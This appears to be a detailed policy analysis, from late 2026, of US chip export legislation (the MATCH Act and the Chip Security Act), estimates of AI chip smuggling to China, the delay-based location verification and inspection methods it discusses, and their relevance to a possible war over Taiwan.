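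The conflict will take years to become serious, because TSMC is expanding in Taiwan as well. Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six overseas. In January 2026 Lutnick set a goal of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible the following month. Even if Arizona reached 30 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity, a war that stopped the fabs in Taiwan would still remove most of the rest, a far larger loss than the shortage of 2026.

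Taiwan can influence how fast its position changes. If it kept the newest processes and much of the packaging at home, American companies would continue to need it, but the Arizona plants would be less useful in a blockade. Moving packaging to the United States would help both countries' chip customers survive a blockade, but Taiwan would lose some leverage. It might be more willing to do so in exchange for things that would help it hold out, such as air defenses, fuel storage or gas tankers, than for the tariff relief it got in the January agreement.

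## The MATCH Act and control of chipmaking machines

Fabs in Arizona, Taiwan and China can't work without machines from ASML and a few other suppliers. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would use China's dependence in peacetime by banning the sale to China of machines that Chinese companies can't yet make, restricting the servicing of machines already there, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. On December 8, 2026, the House and the Senate both put the measure in their drafts of the annual defense bill, which were still awaiting a vote on December 9.

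### Why a machine needs its maker

Lithography machines need continual support from their maker, whereas an AI chip can run for years without any help from Nvidia. An immersion DUV machine sends laser light through lenses and a thin film of water onto a moving wafer. Over time, the laser wears out, the lenses degrade and the parts that position the wafer drift out of alignment. ASML supplies spare parts and software updates, and its engineers repair and adjust the machines. This dependence could also help allied governments disable captured chip plants in Taiwan.

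Alignment matters most for advanced chips. In 2019 the Netherlands, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese fabs therefore print the smallest features by exposing each wafer several times with DUV machines, and every exposure must line up with the ones before it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that this method costs more and yields fewer working chips, but is good enough for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. FDD Action, a Washington group that supports the bill, considers DUV lithography the step in China's AI chip production that other countries can most easily control.

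Chipmaking machines are also easier to monitor than chips because they are large, only a few companies make them, and specialists have to install them. ASML presumably also learns from service visits where its machines are and whether they are running. If the visits stopped, allied governments would lose some of that information.

### What the bill would forbid

US export controls keep American toolmakers out of many Chinese fabs, but their foreign competitors can still sell there. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), written in support of the MATCH Act, says the bill would close this gap. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets and notes that the bill also has a commercial motive, because the gap puts American producers at a disadvantage.

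The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) bans sales of certain machines to China as a whole. The list includes all immersion DUV machines, some etching and deposition tools, and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory. It also covers any other machine or component that uses American technology and that China can't produce well enough or in large enough numbers. To get a machine off the list on those grounds, makers in China and the other "countries of concern" (Russia, Iran and North Korea) would have to meet 75 percent of those countries' demand, and chipmakers elsewhere would have to consider their product at least as good as the market leader's.

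A stricter ban would stop certain fabs from buying even ordinary equipment if it contained American technology. It would cover Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, every plant belonging to a Chinese maker of chipmaking machines, and every plant of five named companies: the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. The countrywide ban would exempt foreign-owned fabs that already operate in China, such as TSMC's plant in Nanjing, but not new ones.

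Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and fabs it covers. Meanwhile they negotiate with allies and consider what to offer them in return.
2. By day 150, they certify for each supplier country whether it has matching controls. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country that is taking concrete steps.
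3. If a country has not acted, the Commerce Department applies American rules to its machines, bans their export to China and refuses licenses to service them in the listed fabs.
4. The department can lift these rules once the country adopts its own, and has to restore them if the country later weakens its controls.

American jurisdiction would extend to foreign machines with any American content, or with chips made using American tools. ASML could hardly avoid this, because it manufactures in San Diego and Connecticut. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that kept servicing Chinese machines could in theory face fines, the seizure of assets and the loss of American technology. Cutting ASML off from American technology would also hurt the United States, because TSMC and Intel need ASML's machines. Washington would be reluctant to do this, but ASML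 would probably comply anyway because it has so much business in the United States.

The bill's terms have changed several times. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered in committee in April, gave allies more time. The December text returned to 150 days, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* (Stan, 2026).

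| | Senate bill, April | House committee version, April | Defense bill, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Servicing listed fabs | License required, with a policy of refusal | License required | License required |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

If President Trump signed the December version on the last day of 2026, allies would have until May 30, 2027. The rules on servicing could prove stricter or looser than they look, because a license requirement without a policy of refusal leaves much of the decision to officials. Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, said that lawmakers had softened the original bill, but that the softened version would still block several important machines that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense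 bill with new China chip restrictions*).

### The machines in China and ASML's sales

IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese fabs. That count probably leaves out many older or simpler machines. ASML sold 279 DUV systems in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), and China has long been one of its largest markets.

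A deadline gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy early. The reported purchases come to about $6 billion a year, or 80 machines if each cost $75 million. At that rate, China would receive another 33 machines during a 150-day wait, or 53 during the 240-day wait in the House committee version. Fabs could also stock up on spare parts, which are easier to store. The Senate bill requires officials to report steps against stockpiling, but only if they want to extend the deadline.

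Estimates of what ASML could lose depend on what they include:

- **Servicing.** The figure usually cited is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.
- **Sales of the affected machines.** The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion was at risk.
- **Everything ASML sells in China.** IO+ gives up to $9 billion.

ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 percent of that, or about €9.5 billion, so the highest estimate assumes that ASML would lose nearly all its business in China. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts the Chinese share at about a fifth, which would be about €6.5 billion of 2025 sales, toward the top of Morningstar's range.

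Morningstar also thought that ASML could sell most of the machines to other customers because demand is strong. This makes the loss smaller than it looks, at least while the chip shortage lasts. Service revenue is harder to replace, since the machines already in China would stay there.

### What a fab loses without service

The House and Senate texts define servicing the same way, and broadly. The definition includes remote help, training and advice on maintenance as well as repairs. A separate ban on exports to the listed fabs would cut off spare parts. Chinese fabs could replace some of this help more easily than the rest:

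| Service | What the fab would lose | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, testing and process adjustments | Accurate alignment between layers | The fab's own engineers, who know the machine less well |
| Repairs and overhauls | Quick recovery from breakdowns | Stockpiled parts, parts from idle machines, local copies |
| Software updates | Fixes for faults, and gains in speed or accuracy | None needed at first, since the installed version still works |
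| Installation and training | Fast use of new or relocated machines | Engineers who learned on earlier machines |

Without servicing, a fab's machines would probably lose precision before they stopped working. Advanced chips would suffer first, because a small alignment error can ruin a chip that needs several exposures per layer. A machine no longer accurate enough for Huawei's AI processors could still print simpler chips for cars or missiles. Losing service would therefore damage China's AI industry more than its production of most weapons.

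How quickly this would happen is uncertain. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's parts, but DUV machines are simpler and Chinese engineers have much more experience with them. If 1 percent of the working machines failed each month, 79 percent would still be running after two years. At 3 percent a month, fewer than half would. Fabs could slow the decline by taking parts from their worst machines and saving the best ones for advanced chips.

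Chinese companies have made more progress on some parts than on others. The House committee version directs officials to consider restricting light sources, lasers, optics, certain power equipment and the chucks that hold wafers in place, which suggests its drafters thought China still needed foreign suppliers for them. Complete lithography machines are even harder to make. James reported output of five a year, which would meet about 6 percent of a demand for 80, far below the bill's 75 percent threshold. Low and colleagues did not expect Chinese companies to make immersion machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s, several years after the December version of the law would expire.

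### The Dutch objections and the sponsors' answers

The Dutch government objects most strongly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far". In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and said existing rules and agreements made it unnecessary. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

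The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most lasting way to align controls. But allies would be negotiating under a deadline, and the United States would impose its own rules if the talks failed. According to ChinaTalk, Washington used to adopt stricter controls first and then give the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up, and Congress thinks they have had long enough. That may justify a deadline, but Jetten's complaint is about who should decide.

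Critics in the Netherlands also accuse the United States of a double standard, because it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. The December defense bill would partly answer this criticism by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, but Washington still allows sales of the older H200 case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

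Another objection is that China would retaliate. Under decrees it issued in 2026, it can severely punish a foreign firm that abandons a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese law. Beijing could also restrict exports of raw materials, as it has done with germanium. In July it denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The threat of retaliation is credible, since China cut off exports of Nexperia's chips within days of the Dutch government taking control of the company.

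ASML has told Dutch lawmakers that the restrictions could also backfire. Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the machines they have, and fabs with no foreign supplier would have to buy whatever Chinese toolmakers could offer. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replied that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry in any case and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market".

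Moolenaar is probably right that continued sales won't persuade China to give up on making its own machines. But a ban could speed up that work. Chinese fabs now have good reason to prefer ASML's machines to unproven local ones, and a ban would send many more customers to Chinese toolmakers, which improve their products partly by fixing problems that customers find. It is hard to judge how much time this would save. China already has hundreds of machines to study, and it still has to replace ASML's specialized suppliers.

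The bill could also affect companies far from the AI industry. SMIC and Hua Hong make many ordinary chips for products such as cars and appliances, and the strictest rules cover all their plants, including those that make no advanced chips. If these plants could no longer get their machines serviced, their customers might face a shortage like the one that held up carmakers in 2021. Japanese toolmakers such as Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would also lose sales. A law aimed only at advanced production would avoid much of this damage, but Chinese companies could then move machines from ordinary plants to advanced ones.

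### What the law would add in a war

In a war between China and the United States, sales and servicing of chipmaking machines would probably stop even without the MATCH Act. The law would then matter only for the chipmaking capacity China had lost or failed to gain before the war.

Suppose a share *r* of unserviced machines stops working each month, and the law ends servicing *T* months before a war. After *t* months of fighting, China would have (1 − *r*)^(*T* + *t*) of its original machines, compared with (1 − *r*)^*t* if servicing had continued until the war. The law would therefore leave China with (1 − *r*)^*T* times as many machines as it would otherwise have had, however long the war lasts. A law that took effect on the first day of the war would make no difference. If it took effect two years earlier and 1 percent of machines were lost each month, China would have 79 percent of the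 machines it would otherwise have had.

The ban on new sales could matter more than the loss of service. Without the law, a fleet of 300 machines would grow to 460 in two years if China kept buying 80 a year. The fleet would stay at 300 with a ban on sales alone, or 65 percent of the 460, and fall to 236 with a ban on both sales and service, or 51 percent. These rough figures leave out stockpiling and Chinese-made machines, both of which would help China, and depend on officials refusing nearly every license.

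China's output of AI chips might fall by a smaller percentage than its number of chipmaking machines, because its government could shift capacity from phone chips to AI processors. But every machine lost before a war would leave less capacity to shift.

The law would also settle in advance whether to cut off Chinese fabs, which allies might otherwise argue about during a crisis. The Netherlands, for example, might hesitate to do so during a blockade in which no shots had been fired, especially if China threatened to retaliate.

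But a penalty that China is already suffering can't deter it from attacking, a problem McKinney also acknowledged with withholding AI chips in peacetime. Which effect matters more depends on how likely war is, and on whether losing ASML's service would matter much to China's leaders compared with the other losses an invasion would bring. The case for cutting off the machines early is strong for a government that expects war whatever it does, but one that still hopes to prevent war gains more from keeping some of the threat in reserve.

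### The three chip bills in the defense bill

Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

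On July 15, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include the MATCH Act and two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would order the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require proof that chips sold abroad had not been smuggled.

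*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version of the defense bill because of the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212. Support for the chip measures grew later in the year, after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed. US officials accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denied, and Huang told Congress he had not shared sensitive information.

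Reports from the following days conflict mainly because events moved quickly:

- **December 3:** Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills. Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed.
- **December 8, morning in Europe:** IO+ reported a warning from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.
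- **December 8, later that day:** The House and the Senate released separate drafts of the defense bill. Both contained all three chip measures, in identical language.
- **December 9:** Sjoerdsma arrived in Washington for two days of talks, with a vote possible that week.

The drafts made Gallego's warning out of date, at least for the time being. Both drafts had the same chip provisions, so the two chambers had no differences to settle on them, and a late removal was less likely. But both chambers still had to pass the defense bill and the president had to sign it, so none of the three measures was law as of December 9.

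## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

The MATCH Act would limit how many AI chips China can make, but it would not stop smugglers from bringing in Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The Chip Security Act, in the same defense bill, would require checks on whether AI chips sold abroad have ended up in China or another forbidden destination.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

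Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on diversion (chips leaving legitimate sales channels) and one on resale inside China. For the diversion estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or disappeared, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations are probably false or exaggerated, then raised it because it assumed that only about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales of each and added chips that never pass through a dealer. The median is 530,000 for the diversion estimate and 700,000 for the resale estimate.

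The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Each chip investigators find represents 1.25 smuggled chips if they find 80 percent of them, and ten if they find 10 percent. Epoch AI based its assumption about the detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI used part of that work in its resale model, and a ChinaTalk analyst built on it to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

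Trade records are a better check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest known smuggling case, servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. But customs records also differ for innocent reasons, and not every server contains restricted chips.

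These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, even perfect location checks would miss a large part of the problem.

### The Super Micro case

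The largest case involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The allegations have not yet been proven in court.

The indictment describes the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a buyer it calls Company-1, which didn't have the capacity to store or use that many. Brokers who worked with the defendants allegedly sent most of them to China. The only value prosecutors specify for the servers that arrived there is $510 million, for April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips.

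*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how participants in the scheme allegedly tried to get past an inspection by setting up replica servers that did not work, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. An inspector would have discovered the fraud by switching on a few servers, but not by only comparing the stickers with a list.

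BIS, the export control agency, put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. The hold could prevent further sales but not recover chips that had already reached China. A guilty plea doesn't recover such chips either. In a smaller case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100 chips sold through the company Hao Global reached China.

Paperwork is a common weak point. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server company in California. According to *5G CATS*, the indictment alleges that false documents about the end users helped send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

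A simple count of chips can raise suspicion, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have been in storage or in transit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2026, prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao with conspiring to divert servers to China. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) identifies Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed.

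### What the bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days. Later versions gave the government more time and companies more choice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one of these versions in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

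In June, the sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, offered the bill as an amendment to the defense bill. The text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covers AI chips and servers for data centers that are already subject to export controls. It applies when a company exports them or when they change hands abroad, and makes chip designers such as Nvidia responsible, not foundries such as TSMC. The Commerce Department would choose among several kinds of checks:

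- **Inspections.** Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the approved site.
- **Company attestations.** An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. An American company must also show that it controls their operation, repair and disposal.
- **Signals from the chip.** The chip answers messages from a trusted server, and the time it takes to reply shows roughly how far away it can be.
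- **Other methods,** if they can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

Attestations could cover a large share of exports cheaply, because most exported AI chips go to data centers that American companies build abroad. Commerce could then require stricter checks for small resellers and countries with a history of diversion, since the act lets it vary the rules by region and company.

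The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the methods it plans to use, 270 days to propose rules and one year to put final rules into effect. If President Trump signed this version on the last day of 2026, the report would be due on July 29, 2027, the proposed rules on September 27, and the final rules at the end of the year. Commerce would then review possible improvements each year from 2028 to 2031. The final law could set different dates.

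*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's critique of the March version, argues that these deadlines are too long and that "periodic" inspections give owners time to prepare. The June text also uses "periodic", and under it Commerce may require surprise visits but doesn't have to. The Super Micro case suggests that surprise matters, since setting up replicas takes time.

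The text has other gaps. Commerce may require companies to report chips that fail a check, but it doesn't have to. The new checks also wouldn't automatically apply to chips that have already left the United States, unless those chips change hands or cross another border. That leaves out nearly all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, although Commerce could still try to verify where earlier exports are.

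### How a delay shows where a chip is

Advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity. Delay-based location verification uses this key in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

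The random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance, and the signature proves that it came from that particular chip. No signal can travel faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance from the server to the chip, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometers per second) and *t* is the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the signal traveling both ways. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server.

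Signals in fiber-optic cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so most chips are much closer than the limit suggests:

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance over straight fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |
| 45 milliseconds | 6,750 km | 4,500 km |

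A cautious verifier would assume that signals travel at the speed of light, since some go by radio for part of the way. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, or 45 milliseconds if the signal travels through a straight cable. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Beijing. It could still be in southern China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. To rule out Hainan, the reply must arrive in less than about 13 milliseconds.

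The test can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. A chip just across the border in Malaysia might take 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore because of congestion or an indirect route. The verifier would learn only that the chip could be in Malaysia, China or many other places. Repeating the test helps because congestion can delay a reply, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light. If ten replies take between 9 and 40 milliseconds, the 9-millisecond reply proves that the chip is within 1,350 kilometers.

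Servers therefore work best close to where the chips are supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense server networks near countries with a high risk of diversion. A server in the same city as the chips might get replies in 2 milliseconds, which would place them within 300 kilometers.

The method also depends on the key staying secret and the server being trustworthy. If someone copied a chip's key, another device could answer in its place, and if someone took over a server, its measurements would be worthless. To avoid false alarms from network delays, a verifier also has to accept fairly slow replies, and *5G CATS* calculates that each extra millisecond of tolerance allows about 100 kilometers of additional fiber.

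*5G CATS* proposes to reduce this uncertainty by building a mobile radio into the chip's package and placing a dedicated base station at each approved site. The researchers have tested the timing only in simulations. The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips, so the first rules would probably rely on software instead.

### What is ready now

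Avellar and Grunewald assessed chip checks that governments and companies could put in place within about a year. They rate both on-site inspections and delay-based checks as highly effective. Inspectors already do on-site checks, but these are expensive and intrusive. Delay-based checks are new to export enforcement. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is reportedly developing its own for the newer Blackwell chips.

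The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the network monitored a million chips, it would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. An AI chip can cost $30,000, so money isn't a good reason to reject the idea. Investigating suspicious results would cost more, because a person has to follow up each one.

Delay-based checks don't work while chips are in a box or a warehouse, which is when smugglers often take them. A verifier could still notice that the chips had not come online. If a buyer received 1,000 chips in March and only 600 had responded to a check by June, someone should ask about the other 400. But the verifier would need a list of the chips the buyer received.

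### Registries and physical inspections

A chip registry is a central list of serial numbers, owners and approved locations. The June text would let Commerce keep a registry that also lists each chip's current user, and require designers, distributors and sellers to supply the information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why a registry might work better than searching for data centers. Chips are easier to count as they leave the factory than to find later, because developers can spread AI training across several sites and a government that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. At 2 kilowatts per chip, such a cluster needs about 10 megawatts, far less than a large AI campus.

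Resale is the main weakness of a registry. Nvidia sells through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many more small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia generally isn't liable for what happens after a resale unless it knew the buyer planned to divert the chips. A dishonest reseller won't report an illegal sale, so the chips will stay registered at their old address.

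Physical inspections can catch such errors, but BIS has few people to carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 to end this shortage. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do some of the inspections. They also describe cheaper video inspections, in which an auditor tells staff which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. These are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing video.

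Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a share *f* of an owner's chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*:

| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 37% (the gap in Megaspeed's count) | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Seven checks could therefore have been enough at Megaspeed. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, but the inspector has to choose which chips to check from a complete list and test the chips themselves, because replicas with the right stickers would otherwise be counted as real chips.

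Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The government would name chips by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or a similar office. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to return them in time. One American supercomputing center with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of failures. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so sending in 29 for a check would not be a great burden.

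Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on nuclear facilities that governments had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they inspected an approved data center without asking where the buyer's other chips had gone. Sales records, electricity use and customs data are a better guide to undeclared chips than inspections of declared sites.

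### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, one of the association's members, had privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts the interview, in which Foster described Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

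Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is not conclusive, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own work support it. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in. The association's objection is stronger if it refers to chips from every designer, on every kind of network, within a year. But the June text doesn't require all of them to use location signals, since it also allows inspections and attestations.

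China objects for a different reason. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips. Nvidia said its chips had no hidden ways for outsiders to get in (back doors) or turn them off (kill switches), and argued that adding these would help hackers.

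Huizenga's text partly addresses this concern. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a feature that disables chips outside an approved area, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's security. But it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring these things under other laws. A foreign buyer also can't easily check what a chip's built-in software does, and a company that can update that software to add a location check could add other functions later. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, which would be verified before the chips could connect. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to expect that tracking could lead to control.

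The text covers exports to any foreign country, so it would also apply to chips sold legally to China, such as the H200. Chinese buyers might then prefer Huawei's chips. Other governments could worry too, because location records would show Washington how much compute their companies have. For now, they have few alternatives, because Nvidia's chips are scarce and Huawei makes far fewer. If that changed, Commerce could waive the requirements, but only after finding, among other things, that they placed too great a burden on American companies and conflicted with national security.

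Any added communication channel also creates a security risk. A flaw in the software that answers location requests could let an attacker interfere with the chip or learn about the network around it. Designers can limit this risk by keeping the location software separate from customers' data and allowing it only to sign replies. The servers and the registry would also need protection. Iran published a list of technology sites to attack in the 2026 war, and a stolen registry would give an enemy a much more complete list, with the number of chips at each address.

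### What location checks could do in a war

Location checks would be most useful before a war. Suppose a smuggling ring moves 5,000 chips a month to China. It would move 60,000 if investigators took a year to notice, but only 10,000 if regular checks revealed the first missing chips after two months. A sudden rise in missing chips might also mean that a government was stockpiling for a conflict, although ordinary demand could cause the same pattern.

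Chips that reach China before a war would keep working for years. At the supercomputing center's replacement rate, nearly 98 percent of them would still be running after five years, though that fleet was small and chips under heavier use could fail faster. In peacetime, smuggled chips would lose importance as quickly as chips in a reserve. If the world's compute kept doubling every seven months, their share would fall from Epoch AI's figure of 3 percent to less than 1 percent after a year. But if a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, which is when China would need the smuggled chips most, they would keep most of their share.

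Once fighting began, the different checks would become useful or useless at different points:

| Method | Chips in an allied country under attack | Chips in enemy hands |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Shows what was there before the damage | Gives the last known location and owner |
| On-site inspection | Possible if inspectors can reach the site safely | Not possible |
| Return request | Slow, and takes up scarce transport | The enemy would ignore it |
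| Delay-based check | Works while the site has power and a network connection | The enemy can disconnect the chips |
| Company attestation | Works while the company can reach its staff | Can confirm only that the chips are lost |

If a data center stopped responding, an ally would not know whether an attack had destroyed the chips, cut their power or damaged the cables, or whether someone had taken the chips. Amazon's data centers in the Gulf went offline in March 2026 although no one had removed their chips. Satellite images and reports from staff could narrow down the possibilities, and the registry would show how many chips the data center had held.

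Whoever captured the chips could run them offline. Training a model requires fast connections among the chips but no contact with an outside server, and the Chip Security Act would not require chips to stop working when they lose contact. Nvidia could refuse to send software updates, but the installed software would probably keep working.

A stricter system could prevent this. In the *5G CATS* design, each successful check gives a chip permission to run for a limited time, after which the chip stops. If permission lasted 30 days, an enemy could use captured chips for at most a month, as long as the design resisted tampering. But an allied data center cut off by a blockade would also shut down after a month, perhaps when its government needed it most. A longer permission would protect the ally better but give the enemy more time. The ally could ask for an exception before a war, but an enemy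 who captured the site might benefit from it too.

Rented chips are easier to control. If a Chinese company uses chips in Malaysia through a cloud service, the operator can close its account within minutes without recovering any hardware. The US government could order an American operator to do this, but would need help from Malaysia's government if the operator were a foreign company that refused. Location checks would help identify the site but would not show who was using the chips, so governments would also need records of cloud customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity each customer receives.

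A registry could also help allies share compute during a shortage, since a government can't assign work to chips it doesn't know about. But the checks in the June text don't apply to chips inside the United States. The US government would have to get figures on those chips from the large cloud companies, and should agree with them beforehand on what they would share.

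## Pax Silica and the protection of shipments between allies

Location checks show governments where exported chips are, but allies at war would also have to keep sending one another chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing they have to a joint organization for this. Its members include most of the countries that make AI chips and the machines used to produce them. So far they have agreed on little that would help in a war. The goods they would need to protect travel mostly by air.

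### What the members have signed

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. The Netherlands and the UAE signed later, though some early reports counted them among the first signatories. By the following June, the UAE, Qatar, India, the Philippines, Finland, Norway and Sweden had joined.

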